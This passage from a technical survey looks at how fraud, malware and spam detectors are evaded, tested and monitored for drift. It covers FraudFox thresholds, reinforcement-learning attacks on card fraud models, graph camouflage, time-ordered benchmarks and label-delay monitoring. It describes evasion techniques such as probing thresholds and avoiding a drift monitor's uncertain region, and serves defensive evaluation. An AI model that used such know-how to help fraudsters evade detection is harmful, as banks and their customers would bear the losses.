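- Investigate: −c − (1 − s)f

Passing is better when the first is larger than the second. Moving every term that contains s to one side gives vm + c + f > s[v(m + d) + f], so the system should pass the order if

s < (vm + c + f) / (v(m + d) + f)

Plotted against price, this limit is a hyperbola, which the production system approximates with straight lines. With m = 0.1, d = 0.9, c = $10 and f = $20, it gives:

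| Price of the order | Pass if the probability of fraud is below |
|---|---|
| $10 | Any probability |
| $50 | 0.50 |
| $500 | 0.154 |
| $5,000 | 0.106 |
| Extremely high | About 0.10 |

A $10 order always passes because an investigation costs more than the $9 at stake. As the price rises, the limit on fraud probability falls steeply and then levels off near m/(m + d). Butler and colleagues prefer this to investigating whenever price times probability exceeds a fixed amount. If such a rule passed $500 orders with a fraud probability below 0.154, it would pass $5,000 orders only below 0.0154, delaying many honest customers who make expensive purchases.

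However, the cost table makes the questionable assumption that Amazon earns no margin on an honest order it investigates, as if every investigation lost the sale. If honest orders go ahead once an investigator has cleared them, the limit becomes (c + f)/(vd + f). For a $500 order, it falls from 0.154 to 0.064. It also keeps falling as order value rises, instead of levelling off, so very expensive orders would nearly always go to an investigator, which Butler and colleagues wanted to avoid. An operator who copies the rule should first find out how many investigated customers still complete their purchase.

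### Why fraud gathers under the curve

Fraudsters don't know the formula, but they can find the limit by trying orders of different values. With the costs above, an order with a score of 0.20 passes up to a price of $260. At 0.15 it passes up to $540, and at 0.12 up to $1,380. Below 0.10 it passes at any price. A fraudster who finds a way to lower the score from 0.20 to 0.15 can therefore steal about twice as much per order. Fraudulent orders should cluster just below the limit, because orders above it go to an investigator and fraudsters who stay far below it steal less than they could.

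Butler and colleagues illustrate this pattern with a diagram but do not report how many real frauds fit it. Measuring it would require care because the system passes only orders below the curve, so all missed fraud is there. An operator would need to compare fraud just below the curve with fraud further down, and with honest orders in the same places. A better test is to move the curve slightly. If the cluster of fraud follows it, fraudsters are probably tracking the limit.

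FraudFox gives new cases near the curve more influence on its next update. The weight of a case is γ = βe^(−αD), where D is its distance from the curve and α and β are settings. With α = 10 and β = 1, a case at a distance of 0.01 has a weight of 0.90, and one at 0.3 has a weight of 0.05. Since one axis is in dollars and the other in probability, the weight also depends on how the operator scales the axes.

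Nobody knows the best α and β in advance, so Butler and colleagues train models with many combinations. They plot each model by the number of investigations it requires and the fraud it catches per investigation, then discard any that another model beats on both. If the company hires more investigators, it can immediately switch to another of the remaining models.

### How the Kalman filter forgets

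The fraud probability comes from several separate risk models, which Butler and colleagues call oracles. FraudFox multiplies each oracle's score by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. When a label arrives, which may be weeks after the order, a Kalman filter updates the weights. This is a method from signal processing for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements. It keeps an estimate of the weights, w, together with a measure of its uncertainty about them, Σ:

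- New w = w + aK(z − y)
- New Σ = Σ + a(a − 2)KHΣ

Here z is 1 for fraud and 0 for an honest order, y is the system's predicted probability of fraud, and H = y(1 − y). The gain K determines how far a surprising label moves the weights, and it is larger when the filter is less certain.

In the ordinary filter, a equals 1, so a(a − 2) is −1 and the uncertainty shrinks with every label. After thousands of orders, the uncertainty is so small that a new kind of fraud barely changes the weights. Raising a reduces the influence of old orders. Suppose there is one oracle, Σ is 1 and KH is 0.1. The new Σ is 0.9 if a is 1, stays at 1 if a is 2, and grows to 1.3 if a is 3. When a is above 2, each label increases the uncertainty, so the next one moves the weights further. The drawback is that a wrong label also moves them further. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that some orders labelled as fraud are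 not fraud, and that some fraud patterns have already died out by the time the labels arrive.

The evidence that FraudFox works is thin. Butler and colleagues plot smoothed losses from missed fraud in one part of Amazon's system, with and without FraudFox, and the losses are visibly lower with it. They do not state the saving in dollars or as a percentage, or report what happened to honest customers. They also ran a simulation with two oracles, one nearly perfect and one nearly useless, which swapped roles partway through. FraudFox recovered both with and without forgetting, but faster with forgetting, while a fixed model did not recover. This shows that the filter can follow a sudden change. But the simulated change was not a response to FraudFox, so the test cannot show whether giving more weight to cases near the curve makes evasion harder.

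### Experimental attacks on fraud models

Lunghi and colleagues simulated fraudsters who respond to the detector. Their attacker knew how the bank built its features and perhaps some fixed details of each card, but not the model's weights or the histories of cards and terminals. The attacker submitted a payment, saw whether it passed and used reinforcement learning (automated trial and error) to choose the next one. The detector was either a random forest (many decision trees that vote) or a neural network, combined with a rule that rejected extreme values.

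The table shows the share of fraudulent payments that passed, averaged over the first 300 and the first 4,000 attempts.

| Data and attacker's control | Random forest, 300 | Random forest, 4,000 | Neural network, 300 | Neural network, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated payments, controls every feature | 15% | 75% | 72% | 89% |
| Simulated payments, histories unknown | 24% | 28% | 80% | 97% |
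| Real payments, controls every feature | 87% | 91% | 87% | 93% |
| Real payments, controls a quarter of features | 46% | 64% | 88% | 96% |

On ordinary simulated fraud, the two models had almost the same detection rate, 82% for the forest and 81% for the neural network. But when the histories were unknown, the neural network missed nearly all of the attacker's payments. The forest missed 28% of them, not much more than the 18% of ordinary frauds it missed.

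That second row is also the most realistic. A fraudster can choose an amount, but changing a card's history would require making earlier payments with it, and changing a terminal's history would require controlling the terminal. The real payments are less useful for this question. They come from a well-known dataset of European card transactions from 2013, whose publishers protected privacy by replacing most of the columns with mathematical combinations of them. Lunghi and colleagues therefore had to choose at random which features the attacker controlled. No fraudster could set such a combination directly, and many settings may not correspond to any possible purchase.

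*Foe for Fraud* (2025) has the same problem. It used the gradient of a logistic regression model trained on this dataset to shift the features of fraudulent transactions, and the model then detected far fewer of them. This shows that the model is sensitive to small changes, but not that anyone with a stolen card could make them.

Other simplifications in Lunghi and colleagues' experiment favour the attacker, who always gets an immediate answer, can make thousands of attempts and faces a detector that never retrains. If each failure loses the attacker a card, a 28% success rate over 4,000 attempts means losing 2,880 cards. Another simplification favours the detector, because half of the transactions in the experiment were fraudulent. The forest's reported precision and detection rate imply that it flagged about 4% of honest payments. A bank would have to set a much higher threshold, and more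 undisguised fraud would pass. Lunghi and colleagues say the attack is not an immediate threat to real systems, partly because it cannot yet handle features that are categories rather than numbers.

Researchers are now studying whether a classifier can learn mainly from features that attackers cannot control or do not know. This is the same idea as rating each feature by how hard it is for an attacker to change. Fraud teams already use some features of this kind, such as card and terminal histories. An operator can test their own model by holding those histories fixed and varying only what a customer enters at checkout.

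### Accounts that hide among honest neighbours

Fraudsters who open their own accounts can also influence those accounts' histories, including which other accounts they exchange money with. Many platforms therefore represent accounts as points in a graph, with a line between any two that have exchanged money. A graph neural network scores an account partly by averaging its neighbours' features, assuming that fraudsters are usually connected to other fraudsters.

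*SCFCRC* (2025) describes two ways fraudsters evade detection. In feature camouflage, a fraudster's account behaves like an honest one. In relation camouflage, it connects to honest accounts. If the account has two neighbours with a risk of 0.9 each, adding 18 honest neighbours with a risk of 0.1 each lowers the average from 0.9 to 0.18. The usual defence, according to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), is to choose which neighbours to trust instead of averaging over all of them.

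Such mixing is common in research data. *L2IR* (2026) found that for two types of connection on the review site Yelp, only about 7% of a fraudster's neighbours were also fraudsters. Random connections would give the same figure if 7% of all accounts were fraudulent, so the finding does not prove that anyone was hiding.

Yang and colleagues estimate that fraudsters on WeChat Pay are 83.2% similar to honest users, compared with 41.8% in a standard research dataset from Amazon. The WeChat Pay fraudsters accumulate ordinary transactions and commit a few frauds at random times. To counter this, Yang and colleagues shuffle users into random groups of 32, which breaks up the neighbourhoods fraudsters chose. Their model then creates artificial links between users who seem alike, so that faint signs of fraud in one account can reinforce those in another.

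In a live test, this raised the AUC from 80.3% for the better of two existing models to 93.3%. The AUC is the chance that a random fraudster scores higher than a random honest user. A live test is stronger evidence than a simulation, but Yang and colleagues do not give the detection rate and false alarm rate at the threshold the platform would use. They also do not say how long the test ran, so fraudsters may have had little time to respond to the new model.

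Gangs can also create accounts just to protect the ones they already have. Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, simulated this with fake news, spam reviews and medical insurance claims. The attacker could see the whole graph and some of the labels, and practised on a substitute model. For one detector designed to resist camouflage, the attack raised the share of targeted items missed from 48% to 88% in the news data, but only from 16% to 19% in the insurance data. The miss rate also varied with group size, reaching 99% for the news groups with the most connections.

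None of these datasets contains payments, and a WeChat Pay user cannot see who pays whom across the platform, whereas anyone can on a public blockchain. In *Feature-Context Consistency*, Bayram and Cordy (2026) tested a detector that checks whether an account's features fit those of its neighbours and needs no fraud labels. They used about 153,000 Ethereum wallets, 0.7% of which belonged to phishing scams. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of legitimate wallets, the detector caught all the simulated wallets that copied legitimate features but had no genuine neighbours, and 96.8% of those that linked themselves to the ten best-connected legitimate wallets.

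Applied to all the wallets, these rates would still produce about 7,600 false alarms alongside about 1,000 correct flags. In a further test that gradually made the neighbourhood look more legitimate, detection fell below 50% once the camouflaged share passed about 56%. Bayram and Cordy concede that a fraudster with enough genuine connections becomes indistinguishable from a legitimate user.

How soon that happens depends on how hard a connection is to create. Anyone can send a small sum to a popular wallet, but getting established customers to send money back regularly is much harder. An operator could therefore give more weight to connections that the other party started.

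## Testing a detector before it is deployed

Before deploying a detector, an operator wants to know how well it will handle future messages, connections or payments. The most common laboratory test shuffles labelled examples, trains the detector on most of them and tests it on the rest. This cannot show how the detector will perform in future, because the training and test examples come from the same period and no attacker has responded to the detector. A more informative test trains the detector on older examples, tests it on newer ones, and then adds an attacker who responds to the detector.

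### Training on the past and testing on the future

Shuffling the data before splitting it can inflate a detector's test results because malicious inputs come in families of near copies. Suppose a collection contains two variants of a message from one spam campaign, and the tester sets aside a random tenth for testing. If one variant lands in the test set, there is about a 90% chance that the other is in the training set. The detector will then probably recognise the test message, but once deployed it will face campaigns that began after its training ended.

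Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how far such tests overstate performance. They retested two well-known classifiers of Android malware, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. Their tests follow three rules:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- In each test period, the malicious and legitimate apps must come from the same months. Otherwise a classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by programming interfaces that did not exist when the malware appeared.
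- The share of malware in the test must match its share in actual use. For Android they settled on 10%, from estimates that ranged from 6% to 18.8%.

The classifiers were scored with F1, which is 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate) and equals 1 for a perfect detector. F1 depends heavily on the share of apps that are malicious. If 10% of apps are malicious, a detector that catches 90% of malware and flags 2% of legitimate apps has a precision of 83% and an F1 of 0.87. If 90% are malicious, the same detector has a precision of 99.8% and an F1 of 0.95.

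| Test, with 10% malware | DREBIN, F1 | MaMaDroid, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled data | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Malware in order of time, legitimate apps from other months | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| All three rules | 0.58 | 0.32 |

MaMaDroid's best published score, 0.99, came from shuffled data in which 86% of the apps were malware.

A single score for two years hides how quickly performance declined. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore calculate F1 for each of N months and take the area under the curve, which they call Area Under Time:

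AUT = [1/(N − 1)] × Σ [F1(k) + F1(k + 1)]/2, for k from 1 to N − 1

If F1 is 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 in four successive months, the averages for each pair of neighbouring months are 0.80, 0.65 and 0.55, and the AUT is the mean of these, 0.67. Over 24 months, a neural network using DREBIN's features had an AUT of 0.64, compared with 0.58 for DREBIN itself. But DREBIN did better in the first few months, which matter more to an operator who retrains often.

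The three rules do not cover when labels arrive. Pendlebury and colleagues chose apps old enough for antivirus verdicts to have settled, which takes about a year. This makes the test labels reliable, but also gives the training data better labels than an operator would have had at the time. A bank that tests a fraud model as if it had been trained on 1 June should train it using only the disputes received by that date. Since most labels take about a month to arrive, much of May's fraud would still be labelled genuine. The bank can use the final labels for the test payments, because they are used only to score the model.

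The threshold and the list of features must also come from the training period. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) recommend setting thresholds on a separate validation set. In a test ordered by time, this set would come from a period between the training and test data.

### How detectors age over a decade

Newer benchmarks follow Android malware for much longer. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained several classifiers on 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for testing, and never updated them. The results for LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees, were:

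| | Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware missed | 1.7% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| Legitimate apps flagged | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |

The detector lost most of its value even as its false alarm rate fell, so an operator who tracked only false alarms would have thought it was improving.

In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) at the same laboratory then trained classifiers on apps from 2013 and compared three ways of describing an app: its declared properties and code, its behaviour when run, and the pattern of calls between its functions. When LightGBM used only declared properties and code, its F1 fell from 0.92 in 2014 to an average of 0.36 in 2018–2025. The best combination of descriptions raised the later average to 0.48. Legitimate apps had drifted more than malware, so ordinary changes in Android probably account for part of the decline,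 but the benchmark cannot separate their effect from that of evasion.

In practice, operators would update a detector during eleven years of use. Updating helps, but *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier study, found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time. Both benchmarks also contain a higher proportion of malware than most real collections of apps (about 37% in LAMDA), which raises F1. Like Pendlebury and colleagues' study, they exclude apps that only one to three antivirus programs had flagged. Such apps made up about 13% of the source collection in the original TESSERACT study. Arp and colleagues, three of whom also worked on that study, warn against removing uncertain cases from test data, which a deployed detector also has to classify.

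### When two careful tests disagree

Following the three rules does not guarantee a repeatable result. *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two datasets that follow all of them and cover the same years. DREBIN's average AUT was 0.86 on one and 0.70 on the other.

One reason was that the dataset with the higher scores took its legitimate apps from Google Play and most of its malware from a separate malware archive. To see whether this mattered, Chow and colleagues trained DREBIN on legitimate apps from Google Play and malware from other markets. It scored an F1 of 0.90 on test apps with the same origins, but only 0.08 when they swapped the origins of the two classes, because it had largely learned to recognise which market an app came from. A spam filter trained on a company's own mail and a public spam archive could fail in the same way, by learning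 to treat messages containing the company's name as genuine.

The choice of year also mattered. The table shows the AUT of DREBIN and of DeepDREBIN, a neural network with the same features, on the dataset with the lower scores:

| Trained on | Tested on | DREBIN | DeepDREBIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2015 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 2015 | 2016 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 2016 | 2017 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| 2017 | 2018 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

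A researcher would strongly prefer DREBIN after testing only on 2017 data, but DeepDREBIN after testing only on 2018 data. Chow and colleagues recommend repeating the test over several periods and reporting both the average and the spread. They also recommend dating each app by when it was published, because the creation date stored inside an app is unreliable. When they switched from creation dates to approximate publication dates, the performance of all five classifiers they tested declined more over time.

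Operators in other fields will usually have to test detectors on their own records. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, note that Android is unusual in having large, timestamped public collections that keep growing.

### What recorded data leaves out

Even a perfect test on data collected after the training data cannot show how attackers will respond to a new detector. Recorded attacks contain responses only to the detectors in use at the time, so adding more of them does not help.

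If last year's spam filter checked only the sender's domain, spammers had no reason to change their suspicious links, so a new filter that checks links will do very well on last year's spam. Once the new filter is running, spammers have a reason to change their links too, and the test did not measure how easily they can. Tests on recorded data are likely to overstate performance most for detectors that rely on features no earlier detector used, which are also the detectors that look most impressive in those tests.

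The operator needs a person or a program to attack the new detector before real attackers do. A program can repeat thousands of attempts under identical conditions, as in the simulation that Sethi and Kantardzic used to study drift. People are slower, but they may find attacks that the program's developers didn't think of.

### Specifying the attacker

The result of a simulated attack means little unless the tester says what the attacker could do. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, describe an attacker by goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy, and argue that testers should add the costs to both sides. They advise against the common terms "white-box" and "black-box", which researchers use inconsistently. In one paper, a "black-box" attacker has no data resembling the detector's training data, while in another the attacker already has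 trained models for the same task. A specification for testing a card fraud model might look like this:

| Part of the specification | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get $200 payments approved at an electronics shop |
| Knowledge | The kinds of features banks use, but not the model's weights or any card's history |
| Feedback | Approval or refusal, with no reason or score |
| Number of probes | Three attempts on each of 100 stolen cards |
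| Permitted changes | Time, merchant and delivery address |
| Cost | $15 per card |

The cards cost $1,500, so the attacker needs eight approved payments to make a profit. If the simulated attack gets only five through, the model has missed some fraud, but the attacker has lost $500 and would probably try another bank.

The number of queries an attacker sends is a poor measure of the total effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page. The winners sent only 320 queries, but two people worked on the entry and finished on day 42, after waiting to see how their rivals did. One person working alone sent 608 queries and finished on day 12. Another team sent 9,982 queries, probably with a program that needed little human effort.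 Contestants could also see each detector's score, which real attackers rarely can.

### Altered features and working attacks

Many simulated attacks change only the features of a message, program or payment, which are the numbers that describe it to the detector, and look for a change that the detector accepts. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains why this can mislead. A real attacker has to change the object itself, such as an app, and there is often no way to work backwards from the altered features to an object that has them.

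Changing an object, such as an email, to evade a detector also has side effects. A spammer who wants to add the word "meeting" may need a whole sentence to make it look natural, which also changes the length of the message. If x represents the original object, δ the intended change and η the side effects, the detector receives x + δ + η, and η may undo the benefit of δ to the spammer.

For an attack to count as real, Pierazzi and colleagues require the tester to specify four things:

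- **Available changes.** The attacker must be able to make them. A fraudster can choose a delivery address but not the cardholder's past purchases.
- **Preserved function.** The altered object must still do its job. A phishing message without a link, attachment or request is harmless.
- **Plausibility.** It must look normal to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** It must survive any cleaning before classification, such as the removal of invisible characters.

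Earlier attacks on malware classifiers often failed to meet one of these conditions. In one attack, researchers added entries to the list of permissions an app requests. The app still worked, but a simple check for unused permissions could have removed the added entries.

Pierazzi and colleagues then built an attack meant to satisfy all four conditions. It automatically transplants code from other apps. Using a collection of 170,000 apps, they evaded both DREBIN and a version hardened against evasion, taking only minutes per app on average. Evasion therefore remains practical under these conditions, even though they rule out many laboratory attacks.

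Tests on altered features can overstate the danger when no real object has those features, as may have happened in Lunghi and colleagues' experiment on anonymised card payments. They can also understate it, because they often allow only small changes. That limit comes from research on images, where the altered picture must look like the original, but a malware author can change many features as long as the program still works.

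Tests that change feature values directly, without building a working sample, are useful for comparing detectors with little effort. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) uses this kind of test on Android apps from 2008 to 2020, training classifiers on earlier years and testing them on later ones, with and without simulated attacks. As the gap between training and test years grew, the classifiers became less accurate both on unaltered apps and under attack. Retraining on all earlier years reduced the loss of robustness but did not eliminate it. The attacks kept feature values within valid ranges, for example by never making a count negative, but a working app might still be unable to have those values. The result suggests that an operator should repeat attack tests as a detector ages, but it does not show how often a real attack would succeed.

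### How realistic laboratory attackers are

Many laboratory attacks use gradients, which show how a small change in each feature would alter the detector's score. Calculating gradients requires the model itself or a substitute for it. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers rarely calculate them because simpler methods work.

Part of the evidence comes from Facebook's defences against spam. The system checks whether a program is posting, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether it behaves like a spammer's account, and classifies the content last. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which check was responsible, and the same post may get different responses at different times. A laboratory attack on the content classifier alone leaves out both the other checks and the spammer's uncertainty.

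The researchers also examined a commercial phishing detector. In July 2022 it gave uncertain results for 9,174 web pages aimed at the 40 most imitated domains. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate evasion. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). None of these requires a gradient. Most of the other pages had produced uncertain results for ordinary reasons, such as a new logo.

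This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare, because the sample contained only pages the detector was unsure about. A page optimised until the detector confidently accepted it would not have reached the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues also concede that they cannot prove how any given page was made.

Later papers take a similar view. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice, so it is unclear who would want to do the same in practice. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier reviews for ignoring detectors that operators keep updating. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks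 on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of an intruder using gradients, and favours testing simple changes that require neither knowledge of the detector nor feedback from it.

The main reply is that attackers can replace gradients with automated trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best result each time. The paper assumes this search would otherwise work much like its own gradient-based attack, where trying more candidates at each step helped only up to a point. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) notes that software can run such searches at scale. Attackers no longer have to write that software themselves. Dreadnode, a security company, documents ready-made testing tools, some of which need only the detector's verdict. TheMailer, the kit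 Udinmwen described, automates similar trial and error for scam emails.

Both arguments can be right, because even if few attackers calculate gradients, others may still run a program thousands of times. It is more useful for a tester to ask how many trials the deployed system allows. Someone who can buy a copy of a malware scanner can test it without limit, whereas each trial of a bank's fraud model may use up a stolen card. It makes sense to begin with tricks already seen in practice, then run an automated search with a realistic number of probes. An attack with full knowledge of the model can come last, to estimate the worst case.

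### Checking a reported result

Operators often have to judge a test that someone else ran. Arp and colleagues looked for ten common pitfalls in 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three in every paper. Published results therefore deserve as much scrutiny as a vendor's sales claims.

Suppose a vendor reports that its new fraud model catches 96% of fraud and flags only 1% of genuine payments. The vendor took 100,000 payments from 2025, half of them fraudulent, and tested the model on a random fifth. In a simulated attack, the detection rate fell only to 93%. The table assesses this invented report against a checklist based on the pitfalls Arp and colleagues identified and the other studies described here.

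| Question | What the vendor did | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Is all training data older than the test data? | Split the year at random | Fail |
| Did training use only labels available at the time? | Used final labels throughout | Fail |
| Is prevalence realistic? | Made half the payments fraudulent | Fail |
| Do both classes come from the same source? | Took fraud from five banks and genuine payments from one shop | Fail |
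| Did the tester set the threshold without the test data? | Chose the threshold that worked best on the test payments | Fail |
| Is there a simple method for comparison? | Also tested logistic regression and the banks' existing rules | Pass |
| Does the result hold over several periods? | Ran one test | Fail |
| Is the attacker fully specified? | Wrote only "black-box attacker" | Fail |
| Could a real attacker make the changes? | Altered the card's average spending over the past month | Fail |

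In the vendor's test, 99% of flags were correct, but that share would be much lower at a bank where fraud is rarer, even if the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. If the bank has 200 frauds among 100,000 payments, those rates give 192 correct flags and 998 false alarms, so only 16% of flags are correct. The only check the test passed, the comparison with simpler methods, is also less reassuring than it looks. A more flexible model may be better at learning which payments came from the shop, which would help it in this test but not at the bank.

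The bank could ask for a new test that includes genuine payments from the same five banks. The vendor would train on January to June using only the labels known at the end of June, set the threshold on July and August, and test on September to December at the bank's own fraud rate. The simulated attack would change only what a customer can enter at checkout.

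## Monitoring for drift when labels arrive late

Attackers start responding to a detector only after it is deployed, so the operator has to keep checking that even a carefully tested detector still works. True labels would show whether it does, but many arrive weeks late and some never arrive. Other signals are available within minutes, but most change only slightly when attackers evade the detector.

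### What late labels conceal

Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a day, of which 200, or 0.2%, are fraudulent. Fraudsters then find a disguise that gets 100 frauds a day past the bank's model, which used to flag them.

| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Payments flagged | 500 | 400 |
| Frauds caught | 160 | 60 |
| Frauds missed | 40 | 140 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 30% |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 32% | 15% |

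If true labels arrived immediately, ten randomly chosen frauds would be enough to reveal the problem. The model would previously have caught about eight of them but would now catch about three. If the detection rate were still 80%, the chance of catching three or fewer would be less than 1 in 1,000.

Label delay, the time between a decision and the arrival of the true label, prevents operators from measuring the current detection rate. Investigators can label alerts on the same day, but most missed frauds come to light only about a month later. An operator who calculates the detection rate for today's transactions from the frauds confirmed so far will get 100%, because all of those frauds were alerts.

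Out of 100 checked alerts, investigators would normally confirm 32 frauds and now confirm about 15. That fall is more than three standard errors, the usual measure of how much a sample varies by chance, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the fall would be the same if the 100 frauds had stopped altogether instead of being disguised, so investigators can't tell from the alerts alone which has happened.

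According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), late labels give a correct but out-of-date error rate if neither the delay nor the choice of cases to label depends on the model or the true answer. If either does, the measured rate is also biased. Fraud labels produce this bias because investigators look only at cases the model flagged.

Operators can get an earlier estimate from the labels that arrive quickly. Suppose cardholders usually report 30% of missed frauds within a week. Of the frauds it missed on a given day, the bank would normally learn of 12 within a week, but after the disguise appears it learns of 42. The bank has to compare payments of the same age, or the newest ones will always seem to contain the least fraud. The estimate also depends on people reporting fraud as quickly as before, which may not hold if fraudsters switch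 to small amounts that cardholders overlook.

### Five signals compared

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates on labelled cases | Any loss of accuracy on those cases | Frauds nobody has reported; payments the bank refused | Days to months |
| Input distributions | New products, broken data feeds, mass campaigns | Changes to a small share of inputs; changes in which inputs are malicious | Minutes |
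| Score distributions | Input changes that affect the model | Malicious inputs that join the mass of low scores | Minutes |
| Model confidence | Inputs that the model finds hard to classify | Malicious inputs that it confidently passes | Minutes |
| Disagreement between models | Disguises that fool only one of them | Disguises that fool both | Minutes |

Many drift detectors monitor error rates. Khan and Sadaoui divide them into methods based on control charts, windows and ensembles. DDM, a widely used control-chart method, tracks the error rate and its standard error and records the lowest value of each. It signals drift when the current error rate plus its standard error exceeds the lowest error rate plus three times the lowest standard error.

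Before the disguise, 340 of the bank's 380 daily errors are false alarms, so such a monitor would mostly measure those. The disguise adds 100 missed frauds. If customers also happened to cause 100 fewer false alarms, the total would not change, so the operator should track the two kinds of error separately.

The number of alarms is also a poor measure of how well a model adapts to drift. *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* (2026) used EDDM, a detector that measures the distance between successive errors, on models that classify traffic from connected devices. An ordinary model set off three alarms in the first 500 test samples, yet its accuracy was higher and steadier than that of a version trained to resist attacks. According to the paper, fewer alarms should not be taken as a sign of better adaptation. When a model performs poorly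 throughout, an error-based detector has little change to detect.

If a model's probabilities are accurate, an operator can use them to estimate its performance before labels arrive. If the model gives each of 1,000 payments a 2% probability of fraud, the operator can expect about 20 frauds among them. The operator can add up such figures to estimate the detection rate, a method that the monitoring company NannyML calls confidence-based performance estimation. But if 100 disguised frauds each receive a probability of 1%, they add only one fraud to the estimate. Solozobov, whose *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* reviews this and other label-free signals, points out that such estimates become too optimistic just when the operator most needs them.

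### Why evasion barely moves the inputs

A limit on input monitoring follows from simple arithmetic. Let π be the prevalence of fraud, L the distribution of legitimate payments, and M and M′ the distributions of fraudulent payments before and after the disguise. If only the fraud changes, all payments together follow:

- Before: (1 − π)L + πM
- After: (1 − π)L + πM′

The legitimate part cancels when we subtract one from the other, which leaves π(M′ − M). The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. It is at most 1 between M and M′, so it is at most π between the old and new distributions of all payments. At the bank, this distance therefore cannot exceed 0.002, however much the fraudsters change their methods. If the prevalence of fraud changes too, the limit is the larger of the two prevalences.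 In email, where about 45% of traffic is spam, the limit is 0.45, so a change in spam can produce a much larger shift for input monitoring to detect.

Banks commonly use the population stability index, or PSI, to monitor inputs and scores. The operator divides the data into groups and compares the share of old data in each group, oᵢ, with the share of new data, nᵢ:

PSI = Σ (nᵢ − oᵢ) × ln(nᵢ/oᵢ)

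The customary alarm level for the population stability index is 0.2, which Solozobov notes has no theoretical basis or known error rate. Only a very large change reaches that level. For example, if two groups each hold half the data, one of them has to grow to about 72%.

At the bank, half of all fraud has left a high-score group that held 0.5% of payments and now holds 0.4%:

- High-score group: (0.004 − 0.005) × ln(0.004/0.005) = 0.000223
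- All other payments: (0.996 − 0.995) × ln(0.996/0.995) = 0.000001

The PSI is about 0.0002, roughly a thousandth of the alarm level, even though the detection rate has fallen from 80% to 30%. It would be even smaller with ten groups of equal size, a common choice. Even if all 200 daily frauds moved to a merchant code that previously appeared in only one payment in a million, the PSI would be about 0.015.

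More data would not help, because the alarm threshold is a fixed size of change. A statistical test can detect smaller changes as data accumulates, if it is applied to the right group of payments. Among 45,000 payments, which arrive in less than half a day, the bank expects 225 in the high-score group, with a standard error of about 15. It now finds about 180, which is three standard errors fewer. At that volume, an alarm set at three standard errors would go off only about half the time. Catching the change nine times out of ten would take about 85,000 payments.

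This calculation assumes that nothing else varies. Of the original 500 payments in the high-score group, 340 were genuine, so a public holiday that removed 100 of them would look the same. The operator also has to choose the group in advance. Good candidates are payments just above and below a decision limit, and features that attackers can easily change, according to the list of attackers' costs. Microsoft's search for invisible characters worked for a similar reason, since ordinary mail hardly ever contained them.

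Testing many features separately can miss a disguise that changes which values occur together but leaves each feature's distribution as it was. It also produces many false alarms. If the bank tests 50 features every day at three standard errors, it can expect about 49 alarms a year even when nothing changes.

### An attacker who avoids the uncertain region

Confidence monitoring looks more promising, because it responds only to input changes that affect the classifier. Sethi and Kantardzic had earlier designed such a monitor, MD3, which tracks the share of inputs that fall in the classifier's margin, the region near the boundary where it is least certain. For classifiers without a natural margin, MD3 trains many models on different subsets of the features and counts the inputs on which they disagree as uncertain. If the share of uncertain inputs rises suddenly, MD3 raises an alarm, and the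 operator obtains labels to check whether accuracy has fallen.

Ordinary drift often changes a few features but not the others, so some features of an input suggest one class and the rest suggest another. An attacker can avoid producing such inputs. Sethi and Kantardzic simulated an attacker who sends trial inputs to the classifier, records which ones it accepts, and trains a set of models on the results. The attacker then discards any disguised input on which the models disagree. The remaining inputs lie well inside the region that the classifier treats as legitimate, so the attack succeeds without increasing the number of inputs in the margin.

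The tests used four datasets, including one of 11,055 phishing and legitimate web pages. Each simulated stream contained 20,000 inputs, half of them malicious. Probing began after the first 1,000 inputs and the attack after 10,000. During probing, the attacker mixed trial inputs sparsely with ordinary malicious ones, so accuracy hardly changed and gave little warning.

### A second model on withheld features

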